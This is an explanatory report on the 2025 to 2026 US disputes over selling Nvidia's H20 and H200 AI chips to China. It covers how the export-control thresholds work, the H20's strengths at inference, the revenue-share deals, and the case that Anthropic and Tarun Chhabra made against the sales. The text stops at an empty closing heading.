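# Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic and the 2025 disputes over selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China

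## What is the H20 chip, and who is Tarun Chhabra?

The H20 is an artificial intelligence chip that the American company Nvidia designed for customers in China. Nvidia released it in 2024, with its computing speed cut to just below the export limits that the US government had set in October 2023. Chinese companies could buy it without US government approval for about a year, until the Trump administration began requiring a licence in April 2025. For the rest of that year, officials, members of Congress and technology companies argued over whether China should have the chip. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI assistant Claude, opposed the sales. Its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, had worked in the Biden White House on the export controls that Nvidia designed the H20 to satisfy.

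### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restates the reasoning that developers train advanced AI models on advanced chips, and that a military can use such models to improve the design and use of its weapons and surveillance systems. So the controls target compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models.

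The 2022 rule was based on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as its flagship H100 but has slower links to other chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of 900). The H800 complied with the rule but defeated much of its purpose, since BIS concluded that such chips could train models nearly as well, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University where Chhabra was once a senior fellow. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with three others.

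The main test is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of raw calculating speed. The second is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it because a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, and a low TPP limit alone would have covered old data-centre chips and gaming cards that nobody wanted to control. The third test is whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

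A chip that crosses the upper limits needs an export licence, which is government permission given case by case. For China, BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. CSET gives the example of an application to send an H100 there, which "will likely be denied". In practice the requirement came close to a ban, though officials could relax it without a new law. For chips in a band just below the upper limits, the exporter had to apply at least 25 days before shipping and might get a quicker answer. Chips below both bands could go to China freely unless the exporter knew of a forbidden use, such as building a supercomputer. These rules applied during the 2025 disputes, but BIS has since moved to case-by-case licensing for some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

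### The H20 against the limits

The legal definition of TPP is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

A multiply-accumulate computation is one multiplication followed by one addition. Manufacturers count it as two operations, so the figure on a datasheet already includes the 2 in the formula, and TPP is that figure times the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

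Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying either rate, in trillions, by its bit length gives 2,368 (296 × 8 or 148 × 16).

Nvidia advertises the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that speed depends on "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The speed without sparsity is half as high, according to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, and BIS counts only that lower speed. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 limit and 6.7 times the H20's TPP.

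Staying under 4,800 would not have been enough to free the H20, because a slower chip could still fall into one of the bands on density. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts its performance density at 2.9, against 19.4 for the H100. With both numbers in hand it is possible to run the whole set of tests for data-centre chips:

| Requirement for China | A chip falls under it if | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
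|---|---|---|
| Full licence | TPP is 4,800 or more | No |
| Full licence | TPP is 1,600 or more and density 5.92 or more | No, density too low |
| Lighter procedure | TPP is 2,400 to 4,800 and density 1.6 to 5.92 | No, TPP too low by 32 |
| Lighter procedure | TPP is 1,600 or more and density 3.2 to 5.92 | No, density too low by 0.3 |

The H20 stayed within the government's limits, missing the third test by little more than one per cent. Nobody disputes that this was deliberate. Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that after the first controls Nvidia began to design chips that came as close as possible to the limits. A good part of the later quarrel is about whether Nvidia was exploiting a loophole or obeying a published rule.

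None of the four tests includes memory. BIS does control high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, when a company sells it separately, but it exempts memory already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could thus cut the H20's calculating speed and leave its memory alone, or even improve it:

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
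| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 terabytes per second | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| Link to other chips | 900 gigabytes per second | 900 gigabytes per second |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processors. The H20, Nvidia's chip for China, has higher memory bandwidth than the chip Nvidia could not sell there.

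### Why a chip can be weak for training and strong for inference

Training means building a model from data by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. In both, the chip has to fetch weights from memory and calculate with them, and the slower of these two steps limits its speed.

During training, the chip processes thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. It uses each weight it fetches from memory on all of them, so it does a lot of arithmetic per fetch, and calculating speed is the bottleneck. The H100 calculates 6.7 times as fast as the H20, and in training it is almost 6.7 times as fast overall.

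Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. This resembles training, and calculating speed again matters most. In the second, called decoding, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token and uses each weight only once per fetch.

By rough arithmetic, the H20 would run a model with 70 billion weights faster than the H100 for a single user. At one byte per weight, the model fits into the memory of either chip. Producing one token takes about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The H20 needs about half a millisecond for that and the H100 less than a tenth of a millisecond. But fetching the 70 gigabytes of weights takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21, so nearly all of the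 H100's extra calculating power goes unused.

The gap in this example is about 20%. In its April 2025 paper *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wanted the sales stopped, also calls the H20 20% faster than the H100 at inference. That figure comes from a November 2023 analysis, done before the chip was on the market, and it almost exactly matches the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths. It is probably better read as a comparison of memory than as a measurement of how the chips perform in service.

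Operators serve many users at once, which helps the H100 because a weight fetched once can be used for everyone in the batch. On the published specifications, and counting only the weights, the H20 reaches the limit of its calculating speed at around 37 simultaneous users in the example above, and the H100 at around 295. *SPAD* (2025), a paper on inference hardware, also finds that decoding depends more on calculating speed as batches grow. The effect is limited because the chip also keeps a store of intermediate results for each conversation, the key-value cache, which users cannot share. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this part of the work depends on bandwidth however large the batch is.

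Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off on real workloads in *RollArt*, a study from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They ran a small language model on six H20s and on two H800s, which together cost about the same. On mathematics problems, where the model writes long answers to short prompts, the H20s needed between 49% and 79% of the H800s' time. On a game with many turns, where the model has to keep rereading a growing history, the H800s needed as little as 53% of the H20s' time. The H20 is therefore good value for inference that consists mostly of writing, but not for all inference. These results compare chips of equal total cost, and the H20s would have looked a good deal worse chip for chip.

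### Why inference came to matter more

When BIS drew up its limits, the common view was that training decided who had the best models and inference only put them to use. Two developments undermined this view. The first was the reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Longer chains tend to produce better answers, so a company with more inference capacity can get better answers from the same model.

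The second was reinforcement learning, the method developers use to train such models. The model first writes many attempts at a problem. A program or another model then scores them, and the developer's system adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The first step is inference, even though it happens during training. In one run on software engineering tasks, Gao and colleagues found that generating text took 54% of the time and adjusting the weights took 23%.

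The steps need not run on the same hardware. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Peking University and the Chinese AI company StepFun, proposed using cheaper chips with high bandwidth to write the attempts and keeping the expensive, fast-calculating chips for adjusting the weights. Its example of a cheaper chip is the H20, at about 35% of the cost of an H800. The two groups of chips can be in different data centres, since only the finished attempts and the updated weights have to move between them.

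This is the main technical argument against the H20, and Anthropic (2025) made it in a letter to the White House science office on 6 March, a month before the licence requirement. The company conceded that the H20 is worse than the H100 for initial training, but argued that it excels at generating text, which had become a basic part of reinforcement learning. It asked the administration to control the chip. The Chinese papers support the engineering part of that argument. They also show that a laboratory with only H20s would still be slow at initial training and at every adjustment of the weights, so the chip is most useful to a company that already owns faster ones.

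### Tarun Chhabra

Chhabra, a lawyer by training, served under Barack Obama from 2015 to 2017 on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and security policy. At other times he wrote speeches for two secretaries of defence and worked at think tanks. He returned to the NSC under Joe Biden, at first as senior director for technology and national security, the title given in the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) biography *Tarun Chhabra*. He later became deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security.

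According to the Aspen Security Forum's biography, *Tarun Chhabra*, he coordinated American strategy for technological competition with China from 2021 to 2025 and "led the development of US policy on export controls", along with the diplomacy to align allies such as Japan and South Korea. Conference biographies tend to be generous, and the Commerce Department issued the rules, but the controls of October 2022 and October 2023 both date from his tenure. So does the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of advanced AI chips that most of them could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it in May. Chhabra has since criticised parts of the Biden administration's record on chips.

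He joined Anthropic after his years at the White House, but his biographies do not give the date. In February 2026 he testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. USCC's *Tarun Chhabra* listed him as Anthropic's head of national security policy and as a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. Because he held both posts, it is necessary to check in what capacity he is speaking. The commission put the Hoover title first at that hearing.

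## Why did Washington restrict the H20 in April 2025 and then allow it for a share of the revenue?

The Trump administration said it restricted the H20 because China might use it to build supercomputers. Three months later it promised to allow sales, partly in exchange for Chinese rare earths. The revenue share came in August, after officials had already promised the licences.

### The April licence requirement

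On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence to send the H20 to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages the next day in a filing reproduced by TipRanks, a financial news site. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

American rules already restricted supplies to supercomputers in China, whatever chips they contained. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 200,000 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or half that on 64-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). An H20 performs roughly 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,500 of them in that space would qualify. The Institute for Progress, quoted by Nellis and Freifeld, claimed that Tencent had put H20s into a facility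 for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the rules, and that DeepSeek's supercomputer was probably in breach too. These were inferences by a group campaigning against the sales, and Nvidia's summary of the government's notice does not mention any buyer.

The new licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. This time Nvidia could not avoid the requirement just by cutting a chip's calculating speed and keeping its memory. Exporters also needed a licence to supply these chips to a company headquartered in China, even if its data centre was in another country.

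The restriction's wording also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. In April, AMD (2025) warned of charges of up to about $800 million, and in August it reported charges of about that size.

BIS can impose a licence requirement by informing a company directly, and it did so here instead of publishing a rule. This was quick, but it also meant officials could later relax the policy without rewriting any regulation.

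Chinese companies had placed large orders for H20s before the restriction. The Information, a technology news site, reported at the start of April that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others had ordered at least $16 billion of the chips in the first three months of the year. Nvidia's own figures add up to a similar amount, about $15 billion. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April (Nvidia, 2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to Computer Weekly, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

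Nvidia first announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, but it booked $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. Egypt Independent puts the damage in that quarter at around $7 billion, apparently by adding the $4.5 billion charge to $2.5 billion in lost sales of chips that Nvidia could not ship.

### The July reversal

The Mar-a-Lago dinner that some accounts credit for the reversal took place in early April, before the restriction, so it cannot explain why the restriction was lifted. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended the dinner at Trump's Florida club, at a reported price of $1 million a head. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had shelved its plans to restrict the H20 after the dinner, but the government told Nvidia the same day that it needed a licence. At most, the dinner delayed the restriction by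 a few days.

Huang kept lobbying. In May he called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He met Trump at the White House on 10 July. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying for H20 licences again and that the government had assured it that they would be granted.

Over the next day or so, three officials gave somewhat different explanations for the change. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. He also said that the administration had put the chip into the trade deal with the magnets, meaning the rare-earth magnets used in cars and weapons, which China had begun to restrict exports of in early April. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary,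 described the H20 controls as a bargaining chip in the trade talks in Geneva in May and London in June. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was more concerned with Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. He argued that if American companies stayed out, Huawei would have the Chinese market to itself and could use the income to compete abroad.

If selling the H20 is good for the United States anyway, as Lutnick and Sacks argued, it is an odd thing to hold back as a concession. Both accounts can be true, since a sale may help the buyer more than it hurts the seller. But officials had earlier said the chip was not up for negotiation, and none of the three really dealt with the supercomputer risk the government had relied on in April. The administration's best reply is probably that the risk was always one of degree. Chinese companies had bought the H20 legally for a year, Huawei was improving,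 and China's hold on rare earths could stop American factories within weeks. A government might reasonably accept some extra Chinese computing power to keep those factories open.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 18 July that the April restriction had been right and that the H20 was better than anything Chinese manufacturers could produce in quantity. Ten days later, twenty former officials and other specialists, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the decision to allow sales a strategic misstep. They argued that the H20 was excellent at inference, that China's military would benefit, and that sales to China would worsen the chip shortage at home. Congress took up the concern about the shortage in the autumn with the GAIN AI Act.

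In July, Nvidia had only an assurance that sales could resume. The government began reviewing licences in late July, as the company told investors on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and granted the first ones in August.

### The 15% arrangement

The Financial Times reported on 10 August that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China. Trump confirmed the deal the next day. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated him down. He also played down the security risk by calling the H20 obsolete.

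On $1 billion of H20 sales, the government would receive $150 million. Because this share comes out of revenue, it takes a larger percentage of the profit. If those chips cost $500 million to make, Nvidia's gross profit would fall 30%, from $500 million to $350 million. Nvidia could bear that more easily than the example suggests because it had already written off much of its H20 stock. In late August, the company estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if the political problems were resolved, according to Fortune (2025). The government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million.

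Fortune (2025) reported that Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive technology to China. But it was unclear exactly what the model was. Nvidia's August filing, which Capital Brief quotes, refers only to an "expectation" among officials that the government would receive 15%, and the government had not published any regulation to that effect. Nvidia also warned shareholders that a request for a percentage of its revenue might expose the company to litigation.

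### The legal objections

Article I of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has read this strictly, ruling in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) that a harbour charge of 0.125% of a cargo's value could not be applied to exports. The government had defended the charge as a fee for using ports, but the court held that a real user fee has to match the service a shipper receives, and that the cargo's value is a poor measure of that service. A charge of 15% of revenue has the same defect on a much larger scale, since processing a licence for $1 billion of chips does not cost the government $150 million.

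The second objection is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS issues licences, forbids the government to charge any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. This objection seems harder to answer than the constitutional one, because it does not depend on whether the payment counts as a tax.

In August, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Commerce Department was still working on the legality and mechanics of the deal. The 2018 law has no exception for applicants who agree to pay, and a payment made to obtain a licence is not obviously voluntary. The natural defence of the deal is that Nvidia did pay voluntarily, since no company has a right to an export licence, the government may refuse one on security grounds, and Nvidia was free to turn the offer down. There was also a policy objection,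 that taking 15% of the revenue would not reduce any danger the H20 posed, and that there was no security reason to require a licence if the chip was harmless.

A lawsuit was still unlikely. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest standing to sue, but they might have lost their licences if they won.

### How China responded

On 31 July, before the first licences, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "back doors" through which someone could track it or switch it off. Nvidia said it did not. In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip and asked some to explain why they needed it when Chinese chips were available. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended senior leaders and hardened their position. The remark may have contributed, but Beijing had wanted to replace American chips for years.

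Nvidia's results show how little came of the licences:

| Nvidia's quarter | H20 sales |
|---|---|
| To 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| To 27 July 2025 | None to customers in China; about $650 million to a customer elsewhere |
| To 26 October 2025 | About $50 million under the new licences |

The second-quarter figures come from Nvidia (2025), and the $50 million figure comes from a summary of Nvidia's next quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025). At 15 per cent of $50 million, the government could have earned at most $7.5 million from the H20 by then. Nvidia blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

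This raises doubts about Bessent's account in particular. The H20 was useful in negotiations only if Beijing wanted it, and Beijing turned out to want it much less than Chinese companies did. The Chinese government may have valued the precedent more than the H20 itself, because the next chip on offer was far better.

### From the H20 to the H200

On 8 December 2025, some weeks after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and 6.7 times as fast as the H20, and its memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second is higher than either chip's. Trump wrote in a post quoted by ArcaMax that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America".

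BIS published the policy as a rule in January 2026. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The written limits now include memory bandwidth, but the H200 still qualifies for this review. The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Nvidia may send China at most half as many chips as it sells in the United States, according to Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

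The government also changed how it collects the money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips pass through the United States before they go to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the 25% is a tariff on the chips as they enter the United States. This avoids the two main objections to the 15% arrangement, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports, and a tariff is not a fee for a licence application. A critic could still say that the tariff is an export tax in substance, because the chips are only imported so that they can be sent on to China.

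Many members of Congress, including Republicans, disliked the decision. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would require Congress to be notified of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Sacks opposed the bill, but the committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Roll Call, 2026).

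### Where the sales stand in late 2026

In November 2026 Mast published the licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The Pentagon lists both as companies with military ties. BIS staff may have had little time to review the applications. Three people told The Information that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed them to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

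Beijing again held up deliveries that Washington had approved. In May it had still not formally approved imports of the H200, and Nvidia left Chinese data centres out of its forecast, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licences that China granted case by case, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law those chips had already reached China.

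Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use the H200 for training and Chinese chips for inference. If so, the H20 has little role left, because it is weak at training and competes with Chinese chips for inference.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 50 times what it had earned from H20 licences a year earlier. This is far less than 600,000 H200s would cost, so either Nvidia had not booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales in that quarter or the two unnamed people's estimate was too high. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason.

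Two days later a BIS rule came into force that requires a licence for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026). The rule makes it harder for these companies to rent access abroad to chips they cannot import. They have also gone back to buying weaker chips that comply with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

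## Why did Anthropic and Chhabra oppose selling such chips to China, and how strong is their case?

Anthropic opposed H20 sales mainly because the chip would give Chinese companies memory bandwidth that Chinese manufacturers could not supply in quantity. Chhabra argued more broadly that China lacks little except compute and that the next few years matter most. Evidence from 2026 supports both of them on how far Chinese chipmaking lags, but it gives much less support to the idea that chip controls keep Chinese AI models far behind.

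### What Anthropic asked for

In its letter of 6 March 2025, Anthropic called the H20 a loophole and urged the White House to close it quickly. The company expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, when chips sold in 2025 would still be running. It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The government restricted the H20 in April, but this does not show that Anthropic influenced the decision. Others also wanted the restriction, and officials justified it by citing concerns about supercomputers, not text generation.

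Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage*, published on 30 April 2025, mainly defends the Diffusion Rule. The company argued that by 2027 a country with older chips might pay ten times as much to train a model as one with the latest American chips.

Anthropic objected on 23 July, about a week after the administration reversed itself on the H20. It conceded that Huawei's chips calculate faster than the H20, but said that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which limits inference, and that Huawei was struggling to produce in volume. Anthropic argued that selling the H20 would therefore make up for a major shortage of AI chips in China, and would not divert the Chinese Communist Party from its pursuit of self-reliance.

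The bandwidth claim was correct when Anthropic made it. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, moves 3.2 terabytes of data per second, compared with 4.0 for the H20, according to the research group Epoch AI. But Huawei planned to start mass production of the Ascend 950DT in late 2026, and that chip matches the H20's bandwidth and calculates more than three times as fast. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them this year.

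On 4 September 2025 Anthropic applied a similar policy to its own products. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any business more than 50% owned by companies from China or another unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law can force such companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models, a practice known as distillation.

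### Chhabra's argument

Chhabra recorded an interview with the podcast ChinaTalk on the day of that announcement. On 2 December he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, using both his Anthropic and Hoover titles. He wrote much of the testimony as "we", meaning Anthropic, so it is partly a company statement.

He did not name the H20 on either occasion, and he appears not to have named it in any public statement. In his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Chhabra praised the administration for refusing to sell China Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, and urged it to refuse the H200 as well. Trump approved the H200 six days later. Chhabra's view of the H20 is still easy to infer from his remark in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*: "We don't think our hardware should be powering Chinese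 data centers."

Chhabra argues that advanced AI takes energy, talent and compute, and that China meaningfully lags only in compute. He told the senators that China added more than ten times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States in 2024. He also argues that whatever AI Chinese companies build will reach China's military. He thinks transformative AI may arrive within about three years, so a lead during those years is worth more than a lead later. And he expects China to replace American chips as soon as it can, whatever Washington sells it, so the United States gives up little by holding back.

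Their case depends heavily on Chhabra's three-year forecast. He told ChinaTalk that listeners should discount it, but that even a 60% or 70% chance of it being right has large implications for strategy. If AI develops more slowly than he expects, a temporary lead is worth less, and the drawbacks of the controls (lost revenue and faster Chinese chipmaking) matter more.

### Would the chips help China's military?

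Huang dismissed concerns about military use in a July 2025 interview with CNN (2025). He argued that China's armed forces would not build on American technology because Washington could cut them off at any time and China already had plenty of supercomputers.

This is plausible for weapons systems, but Chhabra's concern is about commercial AI. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. Companies that already sell cloud computing and cybersecurity to the state will sell it AI too. He conceded that nuclear modelling and weapons design use too few chips for export controls to affect them much. Huang's answer does not apply to commercial AI, because a model Alibaba trains on Nvidia chips still works if the supply of chips stops.

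Huang's answer also weakens his own side's case. If the risk of being cut off deters China's generals from relying on Nvidia, it should also deter the officials who decide what Chinese companies may buy.

Chhabra's main example of the danger was a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The case counts against Huang's claim that the Chinese state avoids American technology. But it is weak evidence for chip controls, because the attackers used an American model, and limits on chip exports would not have stopped them from using it.

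### Is the H20 too weak to matter?

Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip", according to *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). Along with his "fourth best" remark, Lutnick argued that China can build its own chips and that the United States should therefore stay one step ahead "so they keep buying our chips", as quoted by Quartz.

For Lutnick's plan to work, the H20 has to be better than Huawei's chips at something Chinese companies need, so its age alone does not make it harmless. On the most charitable reading, the plan is to sell a chip that is slightly better than Huawei's and far worse than those American developers use. In 2025 the H20 fitted that description fairly well on memory bandwidth, with 25% more than Huawei's Ascend 910C and half as much as Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

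In a letter of 25 August, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which Moolenaar chairs, proposed a compromise. American companies could sell chips marginally better than the best China makes at commercial scale, but the government would cap China's total computing power at 10% of America's.

Chhabra opposes selling China even older generations of chips. He told ChinaTalk that the West did not try to stay just two generations ahead of the Soviet Union. That approach became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major rival preparing to fight it.

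### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang set out Nvidia's case most fully in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025). He argued that a computing platform with many users attracts developers, whose software makes it more useful and so attracts more users. He said half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that if Nvidia is absent from China, they will write software for a Chinese platform, which China will then export to the rest of the world. The risk is to CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips.

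Huang also valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, and said the H20 restriction had cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales and the US government perhaps $3 billion in tax. By October 2025 he was saying that Nvidia's share of that market had fallen to zero (Ma 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). On CNN he compared the chip bans to China's restrictions on rare earths, which he said had pushed American industry to find its own supplies faster than ever.

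Chhabra answers that Beijing decided years ago, after the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, that depending on American technology was a bad bet. He described Chinese leaders' method as "buy it until you can make it", after which they push out the American supplier and subsidise exports. He challenged his listeners to name an industry in which keeping China addicted to American technology had worked. Beijing discouraged H20 purchases in August, which fits his account. McGuire argues instead, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the refusal was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. On either reading, the offer of H20s did not make Beijing give up on replacing them.

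The evidence on how hard it is to leave CUDA is mixed. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that Anthropic trains on Amazon's Trainium and Google trains on its own chips. Chhabra agreed that if a company can manage this, a determined state probably can too. According to Epoch AI, though, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train some. The change has come first in inference, the work for which the H20 was best suited.

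Export controls may be speeding up Huawei's progress. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in its software, and their feedback could help Huawei improve both the software and its next chips. Nvidia built much of its own lead this way. This is the best evidence for Huang's side. Chhabra's reply has to be that Huawei's software is still years behind and that he expects transformative AI before it catches up.

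### Huawei's output

Sacks wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei, so it matters how many chips Huawei can make. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, as reported in Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He also warned that China was catching up quickly. Anthropic cited his and Lutnick's testimony in its July statement. Later estimates are much higher:

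| Estimate of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 | Chips |
|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| McGuire's high scenario, December 2025 | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 |

If Epoch AI is right, the government's figure was too low by a factor of four, and Anthropic overstated Huawei's difficulties. Chhabra also overstated them when he told the Senate that American-designed chips outnumber Chinese ones by probably about a hundred to one. Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, less than six times Epoch AI's figure for Huawei and about 22 times Kessler's.

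The wider conclusion still holds, because Huawei's chips are also slower. McGuire calculated that even with 800,000 chips, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025. Many of those chips depended on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of such parts. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Part of Huawei's growth therefore came from gaps in the controls, which supports Anthropic's request for better enforcement more than Huang's argument.

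Another difficulty for Sacks is that a company able to sell everything it makes does not lose sales when a competitor arrives. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). While that lasts, most of the Nvidia chips sold in China will add to the country's computing power and displace few of Huawei's. They could even free some Huawei chips for export, which Huang warned would happen if Nvidia stayed away. Sacks still has a point, because Nvidia's presence might push down Huawei's prices and keep developers on CUDA, but his case would be stronger if Huawei had unsold chips.

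### China's compute in late 2026

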